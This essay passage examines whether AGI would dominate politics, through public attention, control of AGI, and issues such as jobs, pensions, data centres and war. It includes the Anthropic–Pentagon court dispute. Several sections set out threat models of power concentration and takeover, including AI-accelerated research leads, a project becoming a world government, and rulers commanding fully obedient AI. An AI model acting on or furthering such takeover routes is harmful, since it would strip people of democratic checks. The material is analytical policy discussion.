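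The public may also be unable to see what is happening inside AI companies. The experiments of summer 2026 led to attacks on the AI company Hugging Face and on government websites in Australia and the United States. MacCarthy and Beier (2026), in *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process*, stress that this happened during research and testing, with unreleased models. If AI systems start improving themselves, that will also begin inside a company. Most of what outsiders know about it will come from people with a financial interest, so listeners will have a reason to discount even sincere warnings. O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, accuses technology leaders of presenting godlike AI as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can make it safe.

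A slow arrival has the opposite problem, which is that voters may never see the question as urgent. Fisher notes that the internet, smartphones and social media all arrived quickly, and that people then got so used to them that they hardly seemed worth discussing. He thinks AI will be different, and warns that anyone who waits for a clearer signal will act too late. But if AGI takes until 2070, most voters will have grown up with AI teachers and colleagues, and each new model will be only a little better than the last.

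Supporters can reply that people are already noticing. In *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, Sinha (2026) writes that safety fears "completely hijacked" public discussion of AI in September 2026, after the Hugging Face incident and the resignation of an Anthropic researcher who warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Sinha also counts at least one such wave a year since a 2023 open letter called for a pause in large AI experiments, so alarm evidently arises easily, though it hasn't lasted so far.

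Politicians may notice before the public does. Soares has talked to elected officials about superintelligence since 2023, and recalls a dinner where other guests brought up the danger of AI-assisted terrorists. One official replied that he was more afraid of a self-improving AI that could wipe out humanity, and said someone might build it within three years. Officials who agree to such a dinner are not a random sample, and the supplement concedes that those who share the authors' concerns can't solve the problem without many more colleagues.

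Governments could also lengthen the window. Clark describes a statement, signed by the chief scientists and co-founders of leading AI companies, that asks the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development. Pacing development would give the public more time, but a government would have to act before most voters demanded it.

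The effect of a late public awakening depends on what has happened by then. It would be too late if everyone were already dead. If AGI exists and people are still in charge, voters can no longer decide whether to build it, but they can argue for decades about who should control it and on what terms. That could still be a political singularity, though it would lack the question that both de Garis and Faggella put at its centre, whether to create such machines at all.

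### Whether attention follows the stakes

Even if most people come to believe that AGI will decide every other issue, they might still vote on other grounds. Nuclear weapons have been able to kill hundreds of millions of people since the early cold war, and nearly every adult knows it. In June 1982, up to a million people marched in New York for a freeze on nuclear arsenals. Two years later Ronald Reagan, who opposed the freeze, won 49 of 50 states against Walter Mondale, who supported it. The economy was recovering, and many voters who liked the idea of a freeze must have voted for Reagan anyway. For most of the period since, specialists have managed the danger while voters have chosen candidates based on other issues.

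Climate change is a slower danger, and people again rank it low when asked about the present. In the experiment by Yeager and colleagues, far more Americans named the environment when asked about the future. They know the danger is serious, but they don't think of it first when asked about the country today.

Part of the explanation is that people can attend to only so much at once, and immediate expenses such as rent compete for their attention. But even a patient and careful voter might set a huge danger aside if they can't tell which party would reduce it. It makes sense for a voter to weigh each issue by multiplying what is at stake by the difference the parties would make. Suppose a voter thinks a catastrophe would be 1,000 times as bad as a recession. One party would lower the chance of the catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points, and the other would lower the chance of a recession by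 5 points. The catastrophe should then count for 20 times as much, since 1,000 × 0.001 is 1 and 1 × 0.05 is 0.05. But if the voter can't tell which party would lower the chance of the catastrophe, the expected difference is zero and the recession decides the vote.

AGI has this difficulty, because a voter could be sure that the whole future depends on whether we pause AI or race ahead and still not know which way to vote. Yudkowsky and Soares think that racing ahead is suicidal. Fisher takes the case for pausing seriously, but warns that China might not pause, and that chips would keep getting cheaper until hobbyists and small states could work towards AGI in secret.

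The comparison with climate change and nuclear weapons is imperfect because AGI could affect people's daily lives sooner than either, above all through their jobs. Fisher expects governments to find it much easier to restrict AI once unemployment is soaring. An accident could have a similar effect. He thinks nuclear power would probably be far more widespread today if the accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima hadn't frightened people. That example partly supports him, since public fear did hold back an industry, but nuclear power didn't become the central question in national politics.

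Leaders might also act without waiting for voters. In *The 2028 presidential primaries could be crucial for AI*, a LessWrong discussion, one contributor doubts that AI decides many primary votes, but thinks a president who came to see AI as a threat to his own family's survival would act vigorously against it, whatever voters felt and however much the companies spent on lobbying. Who holds office therefore matters. *Only Politics Can Prevent Extinction*, a post from April 2026, urges people who accept Yudkowsky's argument to spend less effort persuading politicians and more on replacing them.

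But a government can take a danger very seriously without neglecting other issues. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, summarises a RAND strategy for the United States that treats humanity's survival as one of the stakes. Because the path to superintelligence is so uncertain, RAND recommends spending money now to keep options open, for example on safety research, ways to verify international agreements, and emergency plans. This is rather like fire insurance, which a household can buy without making fire its main concern.

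### Importance without dominance

To show that AGI is important, supporters need to establish only that people can build it and that its outcome would override much else. They don't need to be certain, because a one-in-ten chance of losing control of the future would outweigh most items on a legislature's agenda.

The conclusion that AGI would dominate politics depends on the premises about recognition and attention, which are the weaker half of the argument. If each of the four premises has an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the two about AGI itself have a 64% chance of both being true (0.8²), and all four have a 41% chance (0.8⁴). Eighty percent is generous for the premise that attention follows the stakes, given what happened with nuclear weapons and climate change.

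Different kinds of dominance also require different conditions. AGI could dominate the government's agenda if a few dozen officials recognised the stakes, even while the public was thinking about prices, but it could dominate public attention only if millions of people recognised them. It could divide the parties only if they disagreed about what to do, and none of the four premises implies that they would.

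## The argument that whoever controls AGI controls the state

Another argument for the political singularity works even if the public never worries about AGI. AGI would give whoever controls it a large economic and military advantage, and only a few people or organisations would control it. People who compete for political power compete for whatever confers it, as they have competed for land, armies and oil. So the contest for political office would become a contest for AGI, and a few hundred ministers, generals and executives could start it. Faggella's claim that great powers will fight over computing hardware is a broad version of this argument.

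### How a small lead could become a large one

Control would be concentrated only if one developer pulled far ahead of the others, and the usual explanation for how this could happen is AI that does AI research. In *Superintelligent AI Could Be Used to Undermine Democracy or Entrench Authoritarian Power*, Gultasli interviews Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought who studies this feedback. AI could write better software for the next AI, design better chips, or help manufacture more of them. Davidson thinks the software loop is the most politically destabilising. A company could improve its algorithms on computers it already has, and outsiders might not know, whereas data centres take months or years to build, and neighbours can see them and object.

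He thinks this could squeeze ten years of progress into one. Suppose a rival is six months behind the leader. If the leader's AI takes over the research and speeds it up tenfold, that six-month lag will leave the rival as far behind as five years would at the ordinary pace.

Davidson judges the chance of such an explosion within five years to be about 50%, and he gives roughly even odds that bottlenecks would stop the software loop. He also expects companies to be tempted to keep their best systems for their own research, because computing power used to serve customers can't also be used to improve the next model.

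Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) extends the argument from control of a state to control of the world. If people can make AGI follow instructions, the first project to build it must decide whose, and the obvious choice is the project's own board. If superintelligence soon followed, the board could automate almost the whole economy, build an army quickly, disarm other countries and stop anyone else from catching up. The project would then be a world government, perhaps without anyone having planned it.

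How likely this is depends on how fast AI improves, how long the improvement lasts, and how much the project can do without outside suppliers. Forethought describes the note as work in progress and also lists "not much" as a possible result of building AGI. It considers a private company the least likely to end up in charge of the world, because the company's government has far more force and could take it over. Other countries could threaten the leading country with war, or withhold chipmaking parts, until they got a copy of the model.

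The argument about national politics needs much less than this. A leader whose AI could overpower only domestic opponents would already control the state.

### Ruling without people's cooperation

Leaders need other people to carry out their orders. Davidson points out that soldiers have a duty to refuse illegal orders, and that officials who doubt an instruction can question it or carry it out very slowly. Thousands of people can therefore each slightly limit what a leader does. But developers could build AI for "complete obedience", which would let a president, general or company head command millions of AI workers that never object. A government might replace its staff simply because AI is cheaper, and realise only later that it had lost this check on its leaders. Davidson proposes making sure that AI systems in government also refuse some orders.

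Rulers also depend on citizens for money. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025), an Oxford economics paper, examines how AI could end that dependence. Carvalho's model is a chain of causes described without equations. He starts from four features of AI: it automates thinking rather than physical work, one system can do many different tasks, companies can supply it anywhere in the world, and it matters to national security. He then describes three processes that could greatly amplify AI's effects.

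In one scenario, economic power becomes concentrated in AI companies. Competition with China and a desperate need for growth lead the American government to exempt these companies from rules on land, energy and data. It then funds them, limits competition among them and guards their secrets, until the industry and the security services are hard to tell apart. With cheap capital and light regulation, the companies buy up other businesses. They can also raise prices once customers have dismissed their staff and can't easily manage without AI. Eventually the companies also gain political power, because they can threaten to cut off any firm or country that relies on them.

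Democratic institutions could also break down. Carvalho argues that European elites shared wealth and power in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries partly because they feared revolts and strikes, and that they supported schools and hospitals because they needed capable workers. Those reasons become much weaker if machines do the work and help suppress dissent.

The tax base would change as well. Suppose wages make up 60% of national income and the government takes 30% of them, which raises 18% of national income. If wages fell to 10%, the same rate would raise only 3%, just as millions of unemployed people needed help. The government would have to get the rest mainly from the owners of the machines, and Carvalho expects them to demand a say in how it spends the money. Some of their wealth might also escape taxation. A family could convert its car factory to make robots that grow its food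 and clean its house, leaving no sales or wages to tax.

The last process is a collapse in human skills. A student who reads that AI beats 85% of people in programming contests may decide not to learn programming. Employers then have more reason to use AI, which discourages more students.

Carvalho presents all this as a worst case, and the experience of oil-producing countries suggests it isn't inevitable. Many governments that live on oil revenue need little from taxpayers and have remained authoritarian. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil and still is one, so the institutions a country has when the money arrives matter a great deal. Even the richest oil states have needed people willing to fight for them, though, and a state with robot soldiers might not.

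A president who replaces officials with AI comes to depend on whoever trains the AI. The power to block the president's orders then moves from thousands of officials to a few engineers. The American government had a dispute of roughly this kind in 2026.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic let the military use Claude for work such as offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic couldn't directly see how the military was using Claude and had no technical way to enforce the limits.

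In autumn 2025 the Department of War, as the Trump administration calls the Department of Defense, demanded the right to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that the law didn't anticipate the surveillance AI makes possible. On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, gave the company three days to agree, and said that other suppliers "would never hold any veto power over" the department. If Anthropic refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk and cut it off, or he might use the Defense Production Act to declare it essential to national security and compel it to provide Claude without the limits. Anthropic refused, and on 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to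 stop using its technology.

The department labelled Anthropic a risk under two laws, so the dispute went to two courts. On 27 August Judge Lin, in California, ruled that the government had illegally punished the company for criticising it. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. Lin accepted that the department could choose its own suppliers, but not that it could ban defence contractors from doing any business with Anthropic.

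On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other label by two votes to one. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority held that the law covers anyone who might "manipulate" a product so that it fails to do its job, whatever the motive. Anthropic said it had no remote switch for turning Claude off. The majority replied that the company shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and that the department can't keep using old versions for ever. The dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, thought Congress had meant the law for saboteurs, not for a supplier that openly enforces its terms. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

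On 13 October, Anthropic petitioned the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse predicted that it would probably agree to rehear the case, citing three major cases since 2018 in which it reversed rulings in favour of the executive (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

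The government's supporters see the dispute as a question of who commands the armed forces. MeriTalk quotes Todd Blanche, the acting Attorney General, who wrote in April that military authority belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company". Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, adds the practical argument that a military can't operate with confidence if an essential supplier keeps control over lawful uses of its product. Unlike Amodei, Trump was elected. But Anthropic's terms also worked rather like Davidson's official who refuses some orders. If the government can replace any supplier that sets limits with one that sets none, only the law still restrains it, and Amodei complained that the law is out of date.

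The dispute is good evidence that leaders will fight hard over control of a model, even one that can't yet replace an army. It is weaker evidence that control is concentrated, since Hegseth had other suppliers. The majority's reasoning also applies to those suppliers, because every developer shapes its models through training. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that at the hearing in May, the two judges who later formed the majority suggested that AI's unpredictability was itself part of the risk. A government that fully accepted this view would want to train its own models.

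### Rivals and open models

Control would be much less concentrated if AGI turned out to be cheap. When Carvalho finished his paper in January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek had just released open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. It had reportedly trained one of them for $5.58 million, probably less than a tenth of what its American competitors had spent. If AGI spread this way, small organisations could run their own, and no company could get its way by threatening to cut them off.

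Carvalho doubts that this would solve the problem. AGI might be cheap to train but need enormous computing power for its most valuable uses, or governments might restrict it for fear of new weapons. Profits could also go to whoever builds the most popular products on top of the models, as Google and Amazon made more from the internet than the companies that supplied its equipment did. And even if many firms sold robots, rich people could still do without workers.

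As of December 2026, the best open-weight models are Chinese and some months behind the leading models. At the present pace of AI research, no one could use that lead to take over a state. If research sped up tenfold, a lead of the same few months would matter far more. Davidson adds that no military will want a model "half as intelligent" as its opponent's, so an open-weight model may not help a country much if its rival has a better one.

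Competition among companies also doesn't necessarily spread power among governments. If five American firms had equally good AGI, none could dominate the others, but the US government would have authority over all five.

### What machines might not take over

Jon Lindsay, who studies technology and war at Georgia Tech, thinks this way of talking rests on a misunderstanding of how security institutions work. *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* (Lindsay, 2025) describes military decisions as a cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. Sensors can observe, automated weapons can act, and AI can fill in missing data, but people still have to choose the goals and judge what matters, as they did in the Bronze Age. He expects more automation to make armed forces depend more on human judgement. He worries about more ordinary dangers, such as leaders starting a war because they expect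 AI to win it quickly, or buying AI when they should be training people.

He also warns that AI companies and defence contractors profit from the idea that AGI would be decisive, and he finds some well-known versions of that idea contradictory. One book co-written by Henry Kissinger predicts that leaders won't be able to trust their best intelligence, but also that machines will kill people with very little uncertainty.

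Lindsay thinks there is almost no chance of AGI by 2041, but he means a single system that beats people at every kind of thinking, which is more than this argument requires. His point about judgement is also a weak reply to Davidson, because one leader's judgement would still guide the state if that leader chose the goals and obedient machines did everything else.

He is more persuasive about the limits of military superiority. War is partly a form of bargaining, and people willing to die can hold out against much better weapons. The United States was far better armed than the Taliban for twenty years and still lost. A robot army might have stayed longer, because it would have had no families waiting at home, but it isn't obvious that it would have persuaded Afghans to accept the government.

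Even if Lindsay is right, leaders might fight over AGI for some time, because people compete for whatever they *believe* will give them power. Several European states, for example, spent heavily on colonies that never repaid the cost. But a contest based on a mistake would probably fade once the results disappointed everyone, and Lindsay thinks AI investment may crash soon.

### Power as a means to other ends

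People usually want power to do something with it. AGI wouldn't settle disputes such as whether abortion should be legal, so parties might seek control of AGI partly to win those disputes. They would also disagree about who should receive the wealth AGI produced, and many voters would still choose between the parties based on these issues.

An army can overthrow a government, so control of it matters about as much as anything in politics. Yet elections in stable democracies are rarely about who should command the army, because the rules already give command to the winner. If the law settled control of AGI equally clearly, the winner would control AGI too, and campaigns might not change much.

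Control of AGI would cause open political conflict if the rules didn't settle who had it, as happened with Anthropic, or if people expected the winner of an election to use it to stay in office permanently. In that case, losing would be much more frightening, and people might be less willing to accept the result.

### Countries with no frontier developer

Only a few countries have companies that can build the most advanced AI. Davidson asks people to imagine a Britain with no access to talented people, where the army and intelligence services would soon be in trouble. He thinks Europe could end up in that position if the United States decided not to share its AI. When he gave the interview, Anthropic was limiting access to Claude Mythos, a model unusually good at hacking, and as far as he knew, the American government was the only government with direct access. Britain's AI Security Institute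 has since tested a newer version before its release, but being allowed to test a model does not mean Britain could rely on it in a war.

Carvalho and Davidson recommend different responses. Carvalho wants other democracies to build their own AI. Otherwise, he argues, American companies could withdraw their AI from a country, with an effect like that of a national strike. The country would also need American protection against AI-designed weapons and struggle to tax companies that book their profits elsewhere. He mentions new supercomputers in several countries, including Denmark, Japan and France. But the Danish and Japanese ones use chips from Nvidia, an American company, so they replace dependence on American AI with dependence on American chips.

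Davidson thinks separate European systems would be too weak to be worth having, because the benefits of computing power grow faster than the amount spent on it. He would rather see American allies bargain for access to the best models. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and TSMC in Taiwan produces roughly half of the world's advanced AI computing capacity. The Dutch and Taiwanese governments could demand access in return for continued supplies. To make the deal last, he suggests a "kill switch" that would let allies disable American data centres if the United States broke its promise. If the United States refused to share at all, Europe could consider turning to China. It's hard to imagine any American president accepting the switch, and a European country that relies on American troops would take a big risk by threatening to change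 sides.

Forethought would bring allied democracies into the project from the start. Bigger countries would have more votes, but each country's share would be fixed so that none could gain control by rapidly increasing its population, perhaps with digital citizens. Countries outside the project would get large benefits and credible promises of independence. Forethought fears that without these, they might steal the model, cut corners on safety to catch up, or attack the project.

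Voters in countries like these have no say in whether AGI is built, so that could hardly be the central question in their politics. Access to AGI might be, at least where the government has something to bargain with. Dutch parties could disagree about whether to withhold ASML's machines, much as they disagreed in the 1980s about whether to accept American cruise missiles. The missile dispute was bitter and brought huge crowds onto the streets, but the Dutch also kept arguing about unemployment and public spending.

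A country with no chip industry and little money would have fewer choices. If none of its parties could improve its access to AGI, voters would have no reason to choose between them on that issue. Voters might care a great deal about lost jobs, or about foreign companies that pay hardly any tax, but people could argue about those things for years without anyone proposing to change who builds or controls AGI. So in most countries, politics would most likely centre on neither AGI nor access to it, even if AGI had changed almost everything about their economies.

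### A struggle voters may not see

The argument from power most strongly supports the prediction that AGI would dominate the agenda of a few powerful governments. It gives much less reason to expect AGI to dominate public attention. Carvalho thinks AI companies could absorb a large part of the economy "without much political attention or opposition", because each step would look like a sensible adjustment. Davidson can imagine a few hundred or a few thousand people controlling an extremely powerful technology while almost everyone else knows little about it.

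Whoever was ahead would also have good reasons to keep quiet. A company with a large lead wouldn't want its rivals to copy it or its government to seize it, and a government in the lead wouldn't want to provoke an attack. These reasons would get stronger as the advantage became more decisive. This is a serious problem for Faggella's version of the hypothesis, which depends on the public noticing.

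Struggles among the powerful sometimes become public. For months, Anthropic and the department exchanged emails and draft contracts, though newspapers reported some of the disagreement. Then Trump denounced Anthropic on social media as a "radical left, woke company", which made a dispute about contract terms sound like an ordinary fight between left and right. Others might appeal to voters because they were losing. A company facing a government takeover, or a legislature that the president had shut out of decisions about AGI, would have little to gain from secrecy, and public anger might be its best remaining means of resisting.

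## How other issues could become disputes about AI

AI could come to dominate politics through absorption, in which voters still care about work, prices, their children and war but start to argue about each one as a dispute about AI. Someone who voted on jobs in 2024 might still vote on jobs in 2032, but by then each party's plan for jobs would mostly be about how to handle AI.

For this to produce a political singularity, those arguments would also have to lead people to argue about whether anyone should build AGI and who should control it. If people argued only about how companies use AI and who pays for the harm it causes, AI could come up in every debate while building and controlling AGI got hardly any attention.

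### Jobs and taxes

In *AI should be a first-tier public policy issue*, the economist and AI entrepreneur Sebastien Laye (2025) thinks the trouble starts at work, where companies are replacing junior staff with AI and experienced people therefore have fewer trainees to pass their skills on to. Laye compares the likely short-term effect on Americans to that of the North American free-trade agreement and China's entry into the World Trade Organization, when costs fell but many people's lives got worse. He warns that voters will remember the damage even if politicians ignore it, and says AI could be the main theme of the 2028 election.

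A government then has to decide how much to help people who lose their jobs, and whom to tax to pay for it. It could retrain them, raise unemployment benefits or tax the extra profits of companies that use AI. These are choices about how a technology is used, and they don't require changing who builds AI or how they build it.

The comparison with trade also shows that voters can blame something other than the technology that replaced workers. GZERO Media's *AI will be on the ballot in the 2026 midterms* (2026) quotes Noah Daponte-Smith, an analyst at the consultancy Eurasia Group, who is watching for a politician to take over a party by campaigning on AI, as Donald Trump did with trade. Machines, as well as trade, had taken many factory jobs before 2016, but Trump campaigned mainly against imports and immigrants. Imports are easier to campaign against than a local employer's robots, because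 a president can put a tariff on foreign steel.

AI companies are easier to blame than robots because their leaders are famous. Alex Beauchamp of the campaign group Food and Water Watch told Grist (2026), an environmental news site, that nobody can name the head of Exxon Mobil but technology executives are "real, actual villains to a lot of people".

The people who lose their jobs to AI may also be unusually good at politics. In *When A.I. Comes for the Elites*, Peter Turchin, who studies why societies become unstable, worries most about recent law graduates. He points out that Robespierre, Lenin and Castro were all lawyers, and that the United States went from 1.5 lawyers per thousand people in 1970 to 4 in 2010. Three examples don't show that unemployment turns lawyers into revolutionaries, and the United States has had too many lawyers for decades without a revolution. But it's reasonable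 to expect graduates to organise faster than factory workers did, whatever they demand.

A dispute about jobs could lead directly to one about whether to create AGI. By definition, AGI can do nearly all intellectual work, so a party that promised to keep most of that work for people would have to stop anyone building AGI or stop employers using it. A ban on employers using it would be very hard to enforce if foreign competitors used it freely. If voters would accept income in place of jobs, however, the dispute could remain about taxes and benefits.

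### Pensions and immigration

Laye expects the immigration debate to "reconstitute around AI", because low-paid workers will contribute less to the economy once intelligence and robots are cheap. He expects the pensions debate to change too, as AI creates enormous wealth and people live longer, extending their careers by decades.

The immigration argument depends on robots more than on AI. Current AI systems are much better at office work than at picking fruit or lifting a patient out of bed, so for some years employers might replace their accountants and still want immigrants for manual jobs. Good robots would weaken one common argument for immigration, that ageing countries need workers, but they would do little to change the minds of people who care mainly about national culture, family reunion or the duty to take in refugees.

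AI could make pensions harder or easier to fund. Suppose a country has three workers for each pensioner and the average pension is 45% of the average wage. Contributions of 15% of wages cover the cost. If AI puts a third of the workers out of a job, two are left for each pensioner, and the rate has to rise to 22.5%. Longer lives would then add to the strain, because Laye's longer careers require jobs for older people. But if AI makes the country much richer, the government can tax the owners of the machines and pay everyone more.

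Parties would still argue about the pension age, the size of pensions and who pays for them. The dispute would come closer to being about who controls AGI if a government bought shares in AI companies to pay for pensions. Shares usually carry votes, and a state fund with a majority of the votes could decide what a company built. But a government that wanted only the income could buy non-voting shares, and most pensioners would probably be satisfied with that.

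### Electricity and data centres

By 2026, electricity was the issue that had gone furthest towards becoming a dispute about AI. Companies train and run AI in data centres, large buildings full of computers. According to Lawfare, data centres use 4% of the electricity in the United States and 26% in Virginia, which has more of them than anywhere else in the world. GZERO Media reports that American electricity prices rose 6.9% in 2025 and that data centres accounted for roughly 40% of the growth in demand. Their effect on bills varies a lot by region. In most places they weren't yet the main cause of higher bills, according to Grist's guide, last updated in February 2026.

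Politicians have campaigned on data centres anyway. Abigail Spanberger won the race for governor of Virginia in 2025 after promising to make them "pay their fair share" for electricity. Kathy Hochul, the governor of New York, promised to make them pay more tax. In Ohio, Sherrod Brown won a Senate seat after calling his opponent "the face of data centers" (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*).

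Data centres raise questions about who pays for new power plants, how much water a site can use, and whether a town can refuse it. Companies can settle much of this with money, and paying their full electricity costs would not limit which AI systems they could train. Axios' *Data center uproar scrambles the midterm election* (2026) lists seven companies, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, that have signed a pledge to protect other electricity customers. News From The States' *Trump likes data centers. Congress seems stuck* (2026) reports that the House of Representatives passed, by a large majority, a bill that would make state regulators consider charging data centres for the electricity they use. Senate Democrats blocked the Ratepayer Protection Act in late September because they saw it as little more than political messaging, according to National Journal's *Democrats block Ratepayer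 Protection Act, leaving data-center policy uncertain* (2026).

Some people think the argument about bills and water is really about AI. Brookings' *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power* (2026) calls data centres a "proxy" for wider anxiety about the technology, since they are the part people can see. In a June survey cited in The Week's *The data center backlash*, only 8% of opponents lived near a data centre, and 63% had a negative view of AI. Both figures need comparing with those for people who don't oppose data centres, because most Americans don't live near one and plenty of people who don't mind them also dislike AI.

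Other surveys give the theory less support. Change Research's *Opposition to Data Centers Has Grown Sharply Since 2025* (2026) describes an experiment with two versions of a question, only one of which mentioned AI. Mentioning AI raised opposition to building data centres nationally from 51% to 55%, but made almost no difference when the question was about the voter's own area. This is fairly weak evidence against the theory, because many voters must have already known that the new data centres are for AI.

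The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026) has better evidence. Opposition rose by 12 percentage points in four months, while people's expectations of AI hardly changed. Frequent users of AI were much less likely than people who hadn't used it in the past month to expect it to harm the country (29% against 54%), but they were almost as likely to oppose a data centre nearby (60% against 64%). This seems to count against a reply that a believer in the proxy theory could make, that people had disliked AI all along and had only now found a way to act on it. If that were so, people who like AI should be less opposed to data centres.

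Electricity prices are also only part of the explanation. According to the Salata Institute's *On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices*, people who think a data centre will lower prices are 36 percentage points more likely to support it than people who think it will raise them. That link is about half as strong once the researchers account for beliefs about pollution, jobs, growth and quality of life. People seem to be judging whether a data centre would be good for their town overall, as they might judge a factory or a prison.

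### War

War is the issue that could most directly become a dispute about creating and controlling AGI. AI lets armed forces find targets faster, attack computer networks and build weapons that fire without a human decision. Whether to allow such weapons is a question about how AI is used. But if ministers believe that the first country to build AGI could disarm the others, decisions about chip exports, spying and alliances become decisions about who builds AGI and who controls it.

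AI could just as easily become another issue in the existing rivalry between the United States and China. *American Innovation*, a page from the Trump-allied America First Policy Institute, lists a 2026 brief that accuses Chinese developers of a campaign to "steal, subvert, and sabotage" American AI. American politicians have made similar complaints about Chinese firms in other industries. A voter could accept this accusation and conclude that China is a threat without considering whether anyone should build AGI.

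An actual war can affect AI politics less directly. Dana Fisher, a researcher at American University, told Grist that the war with Iran had raised energy prices and made people more alert to anything else that might raise them, including data centres. The war may well have helped turn towns against AI companies, but it gave them no particular reason to think about AGI.

### When older issues absorb AI

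Politicians and campaigners often use a new subject as one more example in arguments they already know how to make. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) describes the fight over data centres as part of a much older struggle against environmental racism. Black-led groups in Memphis challenged the pollution from Elon Musk's xAI site there. They also wanted a say in whether companies could build such facilities in their communities at all, the same control they could demand over an oil refinery.

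Conservatives also connect AI to other issues. The America First Policy Institute's *America First AI Agenda* warns of pornographic AI companions for children, "woke" ideology in AI models, and lost jobs. It also objects to a "post-human agenda" that rejects the worth of human nature, which is close to de Garis's question about the dominant species. But candidates can win votes by opposing pornographic AI companions for children without discussing what comes after humans, and most would surely avoid that subject.

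Bruce Schneier, a security technologist, and Nathan Sanders, a data scientist, want AI to become part of an older issue. They argue in *AI Data Centers and the Concentration of Wealth* (2026) that the fight over data centres distracts people from the power of the companies. American firms are spending about $750 billion on data centres this year, but they hope to capture the value of whole industries, from software to law, so they can accept losing some building sites. In Saline Township, Michigan, local officials voted against a data centre backed by OpenAI and Oracle. The developers sued the town of 3,000 people and got a settlement that let them build it.

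Schneier and Sanders also reject the central idea of the political singularity. Groups linked to OpenAI and Anthropic have spent millions on opposite sides of elections, which they attribute to both companies profiting from the belief that controlling their products is "the world's most important challenge". Schneier and Sanders want campaigners to drop "hyperbolic discussion of AI superintelligence" and talk about wealth, corporate power and money in politics.

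They are right that the companies have a motive to exaggerate. But a belief that benefits a company may still be true, and a developer that calls its product dangerous also invites governments to restrict it. Their programme also raises the question of control. Besides regulation and taxes on AI computation, they propose "Public AI", which governments or other public bodies would develop for public benefit. If such a project became capable enough, people would have to decide who gave it orders.

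An earlier essay, *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* (Sanders and Schneier, 2026), says that arguments about humans against machines have philosophical merit but "limited political salience". Sanders and Schneier expected a contest between populists and established institutions to be more salient. If they are right about voters, a candidate who cares only about superintelligence has a reason to talk about billionaires instead. A candidate who wins that way might then have supporters who expect a wealth tax.

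Partisanship can also absorb an issue. Beauchamp worked on the campaign that led New York to ban fracking, a method of extracting gas from rock, in 2014. He remembers many Republicans being angry about fracking at first. Then industry lobbyists and Republican officials presented the campaign as a green attack on working people, and it became an ordinary fight between left and right. Only five states now have a ban. He thinks data centres are now about where fracking was in its early days.

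### If AI development stopped tomorrow

One way to tell whether the dispute over AGI has absorbed another issue or been absorbed by it is to imagine that every company stopped training more capable models tomorrow, while people kept using existing ones. If a dispute would continue in much the same form, it is about the use of a technology or something older. If it would end or lose its point, it is about creating AGI. An argument over limiting the size of training runs, for example, would end at once.

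Town bans on data centres would mostly survive if there were no new AI models to train. In November 2026 the Ohio towns of Conneaut, Defiance, Oregon and Sunbury voted to ban data centres that use more than 25 megawatts. Companies would want fewer sites, but they would still need some to run existing AI and store data. Where they proposed to build one, residents would have the same argument about noise, water and bills.

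A national moratorium is harder to classify. In March 2026 US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), a bill that would stop companies from building or upgrading AI data centres. Its findings include the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20% chance that AI will "wipe us out", and a call by Hinton and others to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. Sanders's office describes the bill's purpose as slowing AI development so that democracy can catch up (*Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, 2026).

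The moratorium would last until Congress passed laws that met a long list of conditions. Federal officials would have to approve AI products before release. Workers would have to share in the gains from AI, and the government would have to prevent it from displacing them. New data centres could not raise electricity bills, harm the environment or receive subsidies. They would have to create union jobs, and nearby communities could reject them. The bill would also ban exports of AI hardware to countries without comparable laws.

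If AI development stopped, the officials would have much less to approve and the export ban would lose most of its purpose, but the conditions about jobs, electricity bills and unions would matter almost as much as before. Congress could therefore easily separate the bill's dispute about creating AI from its several disputes about AI's effects. Companies have already offered to cover their electricity costs, so both sides would be tempted by a compromise that dealt with electricity bills and dropped the approval of new models. Even the full moratorium would let companies keep training models in their existing data centres, where better software could still bring large improvements.

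A tax on automated work would remain just as controversial. Companies have barely begun to use what existing models can do, and the question would come up again each time another office was automated. A tax on computation, which Schneier and Sanders favour, is slightly different because it could also fall on training. At a low rate it would raise money, but a very high rate would limit which models anyone could afford to build, so a dispute about the tax would also be a dispute about creating AI.

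The dispute over banning chatbots for children would hardly change. The chatbots that worry parents already exist, and children would go on talking to them even if nobody trained another one. Parents, companies and legislators would argue about age checks and free speech, as they have over social media.

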